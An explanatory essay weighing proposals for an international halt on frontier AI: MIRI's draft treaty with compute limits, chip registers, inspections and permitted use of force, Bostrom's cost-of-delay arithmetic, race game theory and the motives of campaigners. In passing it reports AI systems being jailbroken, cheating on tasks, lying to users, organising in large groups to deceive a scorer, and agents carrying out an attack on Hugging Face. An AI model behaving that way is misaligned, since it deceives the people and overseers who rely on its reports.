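People could go on using today's chatbots. The paper favors limiting what models can do over limiting how much compute goes into them, but it says nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The same problem affects PauseAI's limit on expected test scores.

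A training run is easy to hide if nobody knows where the computers are, so the agreement would also control chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to give the technical body a register of these clusters, with their locations and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

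Companies could keep their chips and leave large data centres where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move, with their owners using them remotely, as many cloud customers already do.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could live on site, install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a declared job to see whether it matched the record. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables could still answer users' questions but could not train a new frontier model. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

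The most controversial article would restrict research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would either monitor such work or prohibit it, and countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

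### A worked example

Engineers usually estimate the compute for training a language model as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

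6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run uses 120 times the compute at which MIRI's monitoring begins and 20% more than MIRI's limit, so the agreement would forbid it. PauseAI's proposal would probably allow it, because the run uses about an eighth of the compute limit and a tenth of the parameter limit. Only the test score could rule it out.

If the developer cut the training text to 1.5 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the run would be legal if the inspectors approved it. The resulting model would probably be only slightly worse. Because nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, Scher and colleagues set MIRI's limit deliberately low, below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025.

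### Why a fixed limit would wear away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, or 27-fold over three years. At that rate, a developer who stayed within the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could in three years train a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is well above even PauseAI's limit. By then, the model in the example would need only about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP.

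The limit on chips would also become less effective over time. After three years, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one H100 to catch the same models. Since an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, inspectors would soon have to check people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable anyway.

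Their main response is to stop the efficiency gains by restricting research. If some progress continues, the technical body could test newly trained models to see how much ability a given amount of compute now produces, then lower the thresholds. Its director could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter to governments, also calls for thresholds that fall as methods improve. PauseAI suggests limits on publishing more efficient methods, and its *Mitigating pause failures* also supports a pause on relevant hardware improvements.

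Lowering the thresholds would work best if efficiency improved steadily, but it sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, which would make counting chips little use. The thresholds therefore provide a few years' delay, and a halt lasting decades would depend on the research restrictions.

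Those restrictions are harder to enforce than a limit on chips because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new idea. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that the number essential to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. That might catch a large secret project, but it could easily miss a small one. A ban on publishing would also face legal trouble in the United States, where the courts have never settled whether the government may automatically classify nuclear ideas that private citizens develop on their own.

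AI systems could do forbidden research too. In August 2025 the authors thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. A year later AI systems were doing some alignment research, so that judgement may be out of date. If it is, inspectors would have to check what people ask existing models to do, which the authors admit would be more intrusive and might not be reliable.

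### Finding hidden data centres

Large AI data centres are hard to conceal. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. A government could disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, but inspectors could visit the smelters. They could also compare the register with chip makers' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres.

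Smaller clusters are more difficult to find, but they also take longer to train a model:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy to find | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Becoming difficult | Day 100 |
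| 16 | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could thus break the rules in less than two weeks, and inspectors might never find it. Such a violation would not be very alarming in itself, because companies had already trained dozens of models above that limit by 2025. The same chips would need more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so with present methods, a cluster small enough to hide is probably too small to overtake the frontier quickly. But it would become far more dangerous if efficiency kept improving threefold a year, which is another reason the agreement depends on its research restrictions.

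Smuggling makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Military and intelligence agencies also have large data centres, and would not want foreign inspectors inside them. The agreement allows less intrusive checks at these sites, but they are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

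Even at a declared site, inspectors would have to tell benign AI work from the dangerous kind. Scher (2025) acknowledges this challenge in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Chips that could reliably report their own use would help, but according to the MIRI paper, these may take two to five years to develop.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's order. However, the council acts only by consensus, and the United States and China are both on it, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To check on each other, they would have to rely mostly on their own spies and satellites, which the agreement forbids members to obstruct. They already watched each other's missiles this way, so the arrangement is not hopeless, but it would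 work less well for software.

### States that refuse to sign

A halt by one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, somebody else would probably reach the current frontier within a couple of years.

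Their agreement therefore puts non-members at a disadvantage. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, but they would normally refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. This threat is stronger than it would be for most products because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

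Taiwan complicates any AI treaty because it makes most AI chips but is not a member of the UN. PauseAI's plan for every UN member to sign would therefore leave it out. Researchers at MIRI suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement on nuclear material: it accepts international inspections without belonging to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Other governments, such as India's or France's, may dislike that the United States and China could amend the agreement without their consent. This arrangement may reflect who has power over AI, but it gives a proud or suspicious country a good reason to refuse.

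MIRI models its proposed AI agreement mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew to continue its programme despite sanctions. The world has survived those failures, but it would not survive one failure of the AI agreement if MIRI is right about superintelligence.

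### The use of force

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would permit force as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, members should normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or there was no time for them, a member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The member would have to limit the harm to civilians, explain its reasons publicly, and stop once the threat was gone. The council would review the member's actions. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the agreement to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

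The rules for using force are broad because the agreement presumes that anyone who trains a model illegally is trying to build superintelligence. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example above would therefore count as an attempt, even though it used less compute than models anyone could download in 2025. A strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and bombing a laboratory over a model like that would surely be neither. But the attacking state would make that judgment itself, and the council would review it only afterwards.

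MIRI's precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran, and the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. These show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in Russia, or in China if it broke the agreement, could start a nuclear war. Members would promise not to retaliate for justified strikes, but non-members would not be bound by that promise, and a member that had been bombed might break it.

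The authors argue that states would act against such a danger whatever a treaty said, and that writing down the conditions makes the threat clearer and misuse less likely. This is a reasonable defence of having rules, but it does not make enforcement against a nuclear power much more believable. Against the strongest states, the agreement would have to depend on their leaders fearing superintelligence for themselves.

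Scher and colleagues think the full agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they accept that governments were not ready to sign it then. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a promise by the United States and China not to use AI to attack power grids and hospitals, then sharing information about large training runs, and only later negotiating limits. But every year of delay adds more chips to find and makes dangerous models cheaper to train, so this slower, politically easier approach could leave governments with a treaty they can no longer verify.

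## Why a halt, and the case against one

A treaty that governments could verify and enforce would still be a mistake if stopping did more harm than carrying on. The argument for a halt needs four premises:

1. Safety research lags so far behind capabilities that developers will be able to build superintelligence before they know how to make it safe.
2. Researchers would use the time gained by a halt to close the gap.
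3. No company or country can safely stop alone, so a halt needs a rule that binds all of them.
4. Nobody can undo the creation of a superintelligence, whereas governments can end a halt.

Scher and colleagues support premise 1 by pointing to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still "jailbreak" leading models by wording a request so that the model does something its developer tried to prevent. Models also cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. If companies cannot fix these faults in systems they can study and correct, they will probably do worse with one that nobody could correct afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend the premise in full.

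In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose thought alignment was going well and argued that jailbreaks are poor evidence against that, because people can also trick a well-meaning human assistant. Belrose also argued that training adjusts the whole network, so it should weaken any secret plan that doesn't improve the score. This argument depends on bad behaviour not improving the score, but before the July attack on Hugging Face, cheating did improve it, and OpenAI's training strengthened the cheating. Premise 1 is easier to believe now than it was in 2023.

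Premise 3 follows from competition, and the estimate that an American halt would gain only about six months on China supports it. Premise 4 makes waiting look like the cautious choice, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that a halt is so easy to reverse. Deaths that occur during the halt can't be undone. A temporary halt could also become permanent, because at each restart date people may prefer to wait a little longer.

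### The lives that delay would cost

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that served human interests could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and so prevent most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a potentially fatal operation and will die of the disease without it. He rejects the alternative comparison of AI with Russian roulette.

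A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. Roughly 60 million people die each year, out of 8 billion:

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million more people die. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay must cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%.

Suppose the risk is 10% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of a halt cuts the risk by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.81. The fourth cuts it by only 0.73, so the halt should end after three years. If the risk starts at 50%, the halt should last about nineteen years by the same rule. If it starts at 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure, even a one-year halt that removed all of it would not be worth the deaths.

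This break-even point depends on several assumptions, some of them ethical:

- **Only people alive today count.** If 10 million billion future people count equally, a cut of about one in 170 million is enough. Even if each of them counts for only a millionth of a living person, the break-even point falls from 0.75 to about 0.33 points.
- **Every death counts the same, whatever the person's age.** Suppose AI would give people who now die ten more years each, while extinction would take an average of forty years from everyone. Counted in years of life, the break-even point is then about 0.19 points. It returns to 0.75 only if AI could keep the old alive about as long as the young.
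- **AI would prevent every death, and straight away.** If it prevented a tenth of them, the break-even point would be 0.075 points.

Bostrom's own models are more favourable to AI. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by cutting everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives a longer expected life as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. The permanent ban that Stop AI wants is therefore very hard to defend to someone who cares only about the lifespans of people alive today and shares Bostrom's hopes for medicine.

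Most campaigners want a halt that could be lifted, so the better question is how long to wait. The table shows some of the answers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The yearly improvement is the share of the remaining risk removed each year, so at 10%, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year.

| Yearly improvement in safety | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
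| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research achieves nothing, people die during the wait and the risk stays the same. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough.

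These results are sensitive to the death rate. Because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, his death rate is 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual 0.75%. With 0.75% in his formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes more than eleven years. Eleven years is too long, since people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age, but his 2.5% greatly overstates the harm of short delays.

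The value people place on the distant future matters just as much. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once. If people also value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the centuries of life that AI might add no longer count for much.

Readers on LessWrong objected to the ethics. One wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Another complained that the calculation leaves out much of what people want, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he was not defending this view as correct, only as a possible part of a better one. A third reader partly defended the approach, pointing to falling birth rates and to a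 survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad.

That defence shows at most that people care less about future generations than about themselves, and even a little concern for the future lowers the break-even point a lot. Still, the objection places a fair burden on campaigners who want a halt lasting decades. They should be able to explain what researchers would achieve in its later years, because people would keep dying throughout.

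### Safety research needs something to study

Premise 2 depends on researchers being able to make progress during a halt. Belrose doubts they could, because researchers learn by testing their ideas on working systems, and a halt would confine them to models that already exist.

Belrose expects a halt to bring back the conditions alignment researchers worked under before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. They had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, so they argued about theory and ran toy experiments. MIRI led much of the theoretical work and has since admitted that it failed. Belrose expects that under a halt, plausible but false ideas would again become accepted because nobody could test them.

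The comparison is weaker than it was in 2023. Belrose thought researchers had little left to learn from GPT-4 because it was already well aligned. If researchers stopped building new models today, they could still spend years explaining why existing systems organise in groups of hundreds to deceive a scorer.

A more serious difficulty is that safety research and capabilities research overlap. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers was an advance in alignment, but it also turned erratic language models into products that millions of people wanted. MIRI's agreement would restrict further training of large models, which is how developers test many safety methods. Officials would have to decide which experiments to allow, and Belrose expects this to slow safety research as drug regulation slows medicine. Broad exemptions would help safety researchers, but a company could also use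 them to continue its ordinary work.

### A sudden jump when the halt ends

Computer chips would probably keep improving during a halt. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year halt and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. When the halt ended, developers could use all of that improvement at once, and AI would advance suddenly, leaving little time to catch mistakes. Researchers call this a hardware overhang.

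If governments simply lifted MIRI's limit, somebody could use existing chips to far exceed it within a few months. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches the limit in about three hours, so in ninety days it could train a model with about 700 times as much compute.

The obvious remedy is to raise the limit in stages and test the new models at each stage. MIRI's agreement would allow this, and its research restrictions would also slow progress in chips. Belrose was criticising proposals such as the 2023 open letter, which did not restrict hardware. But she also doubts that governments would end a halt carefully, because by then ending it might be a political fight that had little to do with the state of safety research. The plan for ending a halt matters as much as the plan for starting one, because a halt that collapsed could well be more dangerous than no halt.

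### China and the less careful

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Belrose adds that the least cautious researchers would take jobs, perhaps remotely, with companies in countries that had not stopped, and that those countries' governments would encourage investment while their rivals paused.

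A treaty that bound both the United States and China would answer this, but sceptics say neither would keep to it, since each gains by racing whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test that claim with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They imagine two states that each choose either to race or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control. If a state that paused wins, there is none, but pausing makes winning less likely. The payoffs are:

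- 1 for winning safely;
- 1 − W if the other state wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all);
- −C for both states if the winner's system escapes control, where C is the cost of the catastrophe.

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes all, so W = 1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 68%, assuming moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.2 in the paper's notation). A state that races against a pausing rival can therefore expect:

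0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

With C = 0.5, this comes to 0.53, more than the 0.50 the state would get by pausing too. The table gives a state's expected payoff in each situation.

| What the two states do | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.28 | −0.03 |

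An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. When C is 0.5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race and get 0.35, although both would get 0.50 if they paused together. When C is 3, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both pause without needing to trust each other. When C is 1, each state does best by copying the other, so either outcome is stable. A treaty would help most here, by giving each state a reason to believe that the other will pause. Racing is the only stable outcome when C is below about 0.76, and pausing is the only one when C is above about 2.16.

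The result changes if one state is clearly ahead. Suppose C is 1 and the leader would have a 73% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. The leader then does best by pausing, but the other state does best by racing, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. A halt that equal rivals could keep might therefore break down when one is ahead.

Roussel and colleagues have shown that self-interest does not always favour a race, but their "pause" is much milder than the one campaigners demand. In the model, a state that pauses while its rival races still has a 32% chance of building superintelligence first, whereas under a real moratorium it would have none. With W still at 1, racing against a racing rival would then be better than halting by 0.425 however large C was, because the 15% danger would exist either way and only a racer could win. This might change if two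 racers were more dangerous than one, which the model leaves out. Two states could still keep to a halt that both had joined, but neither would gain by stopping first. That supports premise 3 and weakens the case for any country to act alone.

The outcome also depends on how much harm governments expect from losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking this risk more seriously, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

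### The power to enforce it

Belrose would oppose even a worldwide halt. She thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe, much more likely.

Bostrom shares some of this worry and adds that a halt with an exemption for national security could move AI into the military. Governments would then develop it with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses, and it might help someone stage a coup. A worldwide halt that included the military would avoid this, but if it lasted too long, no other country could continue developing AI.

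Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they believe the present course creates more, because AI could give whoever controls it new means of surveillance and repression. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world dictatorship. That comparison works well for large data centres but less well for scientists' ideas and home computers. A halt of a few years could probably rely on inspecting data centres, while one lasting decades would require governments to supervise a whole field of science.

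### Now or later

Some people who favour a pause think it should come later. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before putting it to wide use. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can examine the actual system and use its abilities in their work. In one of his examples, the risk is 20% when AGI arrives. Safety research then reduces it at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in this example lasts about 1.3 years.

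By that point the risk of extinction has fallen only to about 10%. Most campaigners would be horrified by a plan that accepted that risk, but the plan follows from Bostrom's assumption that only the interests of people alive today matter.

The plan also assumes that a dangerous system will do no harm while researchers study it. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, so a pause before release would have come too late. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research, because progress from there to superintelligence might take only months, which would be too short to set up inspections and a register of chips.

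Bostrom also warns that if people demand a pause too early and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening. So far there is little sign of this. Developers ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed, yet the 2025 statement on superintelligence has more than four times as many signatures. But signing requires no sacrifice, and people might react differently if a halt had made them lose their jobs or savings.

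Governments could start preparing for a halt before they agreed on a date. They could register chips, train inspectors and negotiate the terms for stopping while development continued. This would suit people who want a pause now or later, provided somebody could recognise the right moment to stop.

### The alternatives

A halt also has to be better than the other ways of reducing the risk.

| Policy | Main advantage over a halt | Main weakness |
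|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Allows systems that meet the standard | Nobody knows what standard would make superintelligence safe |
| Slower development | Researchers keep getting newer models to study | Still leads to superintelligence, and companies need rivals to slow down too |
| Careful developers in the lead | Needs no treaty or inspectors | A small lead gives them little time |

Bostrom thinks that a rule allowing AGI once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that officials would struggle to write the standards precisely enough. Badly written rules could even make things worse. The essay *We're not ready* describes regulation so full of loopholes that it works like an honour system. The people most worried about the risks might leave AI development altogether while less worried people raced on, putting capabilities even further ahead of safety.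 The same could happen if the most cautious companies stopped voluntarily.

Slower development, which Amodei has called for, avoids several objections to a halt. If superintelligence is four years away at the present pace, halving the pace gives researchers four extra years, the same as a four-year halt. They would have new models to study throughout, and there would be no sudden restart. But a company that slows down alone falls behind, as one that stops does, so a slowdown also needs an agreement. Checking whether a rival is going at half speed may be harder than checking whether it has stopped.

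The third policy relies on safety-conscious companies staying ahead of the others. When AGI came within reach, the leader could use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months and says it is unclear who has it.

It would also let whoever was ahead decide how much risk to take, and even a careful company may accept a risk that the public would refuse. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore not reduce the danger, since they could persuade such people to launch a system they would otherwise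 have held back.

Scher and colleagues reject all of these alternatives because nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right that present methods will not work, developing AI more slowly or under licence would only postpone the catastrophe. People who think the methods are improving but need more time have a much weaker reason to insist on a halt, because an agreement to slow down could provide that time with less sacrifice.

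## Why people who accept the argument join a campaign

Far more people agree with the campaigners than join them. The 2026 blog post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes the American pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In his ranking of 39 issues by importance to voters, AI came 22nd. Trazzi claimed that the San Francisco march of March 2026, with nearly 200 people, was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) finds that even among committed advocates, there is a gap between how urgent they say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

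### Why agreeing is not enough

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share a goal may not act to achieve it. A treaty that prevented extinction would protect everyone, including people who never campaigned for it, and one more marcher would hardly change the chance of getting it. A self-interested person therefore does best to stay at home and let others march, but if enough people reason this way, the march doesn't happen.

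Olson concluded that large groups usually fail to act on a shared interest unless somebody forces the members to contribute or gives contributors something that others don't get. Small groups do better because each member receives a large share of the benefit and can see who is shirking. A few AI companies lobbying against a new rule are a small group, while the 8 billion people who might die are a large one.

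People who join also risk looking like cranks. Chris, the marcher who feared a jump past AGI, told a reporter "I know it sounds very crazy and very science fiction" before explaining his worry, then apologised again in almost the same words, according to Yeni Şafak. This risk falls as a movement grows, so it deters the first members most.

### What one volunteer is worth

Some activists answer Olson by counting the benefit to everyone instead of only to themselves. Here is an illustrative case, with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 volunteers raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, and the treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. With 8 billion people alive, the campaign saves:

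0.01 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 4 million expected lives

4 million ÷ 10,000 volunteers = 400 expected lives each

Given the same numbers, Olson's self-interested person would not join. One volunteer's share of the campaign cuts his own chance of dying by 1 in 20 million. If he has forty years left to live, he gains about one minute of life on average. That is less time than he would spend campaigning, so the case for joining works only for someone who cares about strangers.

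Dividing the credit equally is a simplification. Politicians might ignore a movement until it reached a certain size and then give way, in which case only the volunteer who brought it to that size would make a difference. Since nobody can tell in advance who that will be, 400 could still be a fair estimate of each person's expected contribution, as long as the movement has a real chance of getting that big.

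A campaign may take years to grow. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* assumed that the group had five to ten people volunteering more than five hours a week, and that their number doubled every seven months, the rate at which the group says its protests grow. The group would then need about six years to reach 10,000 such volunteers, and many campaigners expect superintelligence sooner than that.

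Others see the small number of campaigners as a reason to join, because one more person makes more difference when few are involved. This argument from neglectedness is popular among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In *Alistair's Shortform*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, Alistair called direct action on AI "extremely neglected" compared with climate activism. He also thought a global moratorium on AI would be easier to win than one on new fossil fuel licences, because the world would have less to lose and the companies are fewer and perhaps less powerful. But governments have not agreed to stop issuing fossil fuel licences, so a moratorium on AI could be easier to win and still be very hard.

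An approach may also be neglected for a good reason. If the researchers who long avoided protest were right that it would damage their credibility, the first protesters did harm, and it was no advantage that few others were protesting.

### When joining could do harm

The figure of 400 lives assumes that the campaign can only help. Suppose it also has a small chance of raising the risk of extinction from 10% to 15%, for example by stopping the careful developers while reckless ones carry on. Because the campaign has only a 1% chance of making the good difference, an equally small chance of making the bad one cancels it out:

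| Chance that the campaign backfires in this way | Expected lives saved per volunteer |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| 0.5% | 200 |
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | −400 |

It is hard to be confident that the chance is below 1%. Campaigners themselves have discussed how companies could exploit public demand for control. The companies might set up a body to regulate themselves, get it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed, and then forbid all research except their own. Some historians think American railway companies did something similar with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain them.

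Fear could lead a few followers to violence, which might discredit every demand for a halt to AI development. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises predictions of AI doom, told Fortune (2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence.

PauseAI's leaders accept that good intentions are not enough and that they have to show their plan is robust. They also say that public anger about AI is growing, so somebody else would organise it if they did not. That is a good reply to people who would prefer no movement, since there will probably be one anyway, but it does not show that PauseAI's own effect is positive.

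Some people reject expected-value calculations like this one altogether, and the example gives them good reasons. All its inputs are guesses. Even if the 10,000 volunteers raised the chance of a treaty by only 0.01 percentage points, each would save four expected lives, which seems enough to justify some evenings of leafleting. A calculation that favors joining on almost any guess should make people suspicious, as Pascal's mugging does. Opponents can also use the same method to argue for speeding AI up. Someone who thinks superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths a year could suppose that 10,000 lobbyists would raise the chance of getting it a year sooner by one percentage point, and credit each lobbyist with saving 60 expected lives.

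The calculation still helps show where people disagree. If a campaigner and a critic both fill in the numbers, they will probably differ most on the chance that the campaign backfires, for which neither has much evidence.

### Duty, fairness and relief

Many activists act out of concern for people they love, without calculating at all. PauseAI's leaders say committed volunteers keep going because they remember that their children's lives are at stake. Trazzi described a danger to "our loved ones" in his statement from outside Google DeepMind's office, reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who had hoped to extend human life, told Huck that she cries about AI every week because "I love everyone and I don't want the world to end".

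The appeal to duty doesn't depend on the number 400, but it does require some hope of success. A parent would pull a child out of the road without first estimating the odds, but would still expect pulling to work. If a campaign had no effect, a mother who thought the world was in danger might do more for her child by spending the evening at home.

An appeal to fairness concerns the other volunteers. Anyone who wants a treaty but leaves others to campaign for it is relying on them to give up their evenings and risk looking foolish. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it their share of the work. Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with the example of neighbours who take turns entertaining their street over a public address system. He thought that a man who had enjoyed listening from his window, but had never agreed to the scheme, did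 not have to give up a day when his turn came. This objection applies to people who never asked for a treaty, but much less to someone who says that humanity must stop AI and then does nothing about it.

Campaigning can also be a relief. Emma, a 28-year-old London bartender, belongs to Pull The Plug, a group that launched in January 2026 and has about 300 members. In the autumn she filmed two other members unfurling a banner at a hotel dinner where a senior Nvidia executive was due to speak. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reproduces a Guardian report in which she said she wanted to show others they "don't have to feel powerless" when they read about AI doom.

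Relief answers Olson's argument on its own terms, because only people who take part get it. But they can get it whether or not the campaign is working, so it could sustain a group that achieves nothing. Taking part doesn't always bring relief, either. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, got a meeting, and heard from a staff member that no constituent had ever raised AI before. The volunteer went home confused and demoralised.

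### Protest, research or a job at a laboratory

A worried person could also do safety research, or take a job at an AI company and try to make it more careful. Denys Sheremet dropped out of a master's degree in AI in Amsterdam before finishing his thesis. "I realised that the main problem is not technical," he told the magazine Dazed. He thought the main problem was that companies were trying to build human-level AI as fast as they could, so he co-founded a campaign group, Together Against AI, and joined Trazzi's protest at DeepMind.

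If companies will build superintelligence before alignment research is ready, one more researcher will probably not prevent a disaster. But a halt would achieve little unless researchers used the time, so the movement can't want everyone to follow Sheremet into campaigning. Campaigners also rely on researchers for credibility. When an alignment researcher apologised for offering PauseAI advice instead of help, an Australian volunteer replied that the group's meetings with politicians could not work without technical research to point to.

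The argument for working at a laboratory is that employees can influence safety decisions and see dangers before the public does, and the objection is that they also help the company go faster. Robert O'Callahan was on a Google DeepMind team that was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. In a resignation statement quoted by thezvi, he said he enjoyed the job but left because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

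Google can presumably hire another chip designer, so his resignation may not have slowed the company much. A safety researcher may also make little difference by taking a post that an equally worried candidate would have filled. Inside knowledge is harder to replace. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned the public, people listened partly because he had worked there, and a protester with the same opinion would not have made the news. But an employee can resign only once and afterwards no longer sees what the company is doing.

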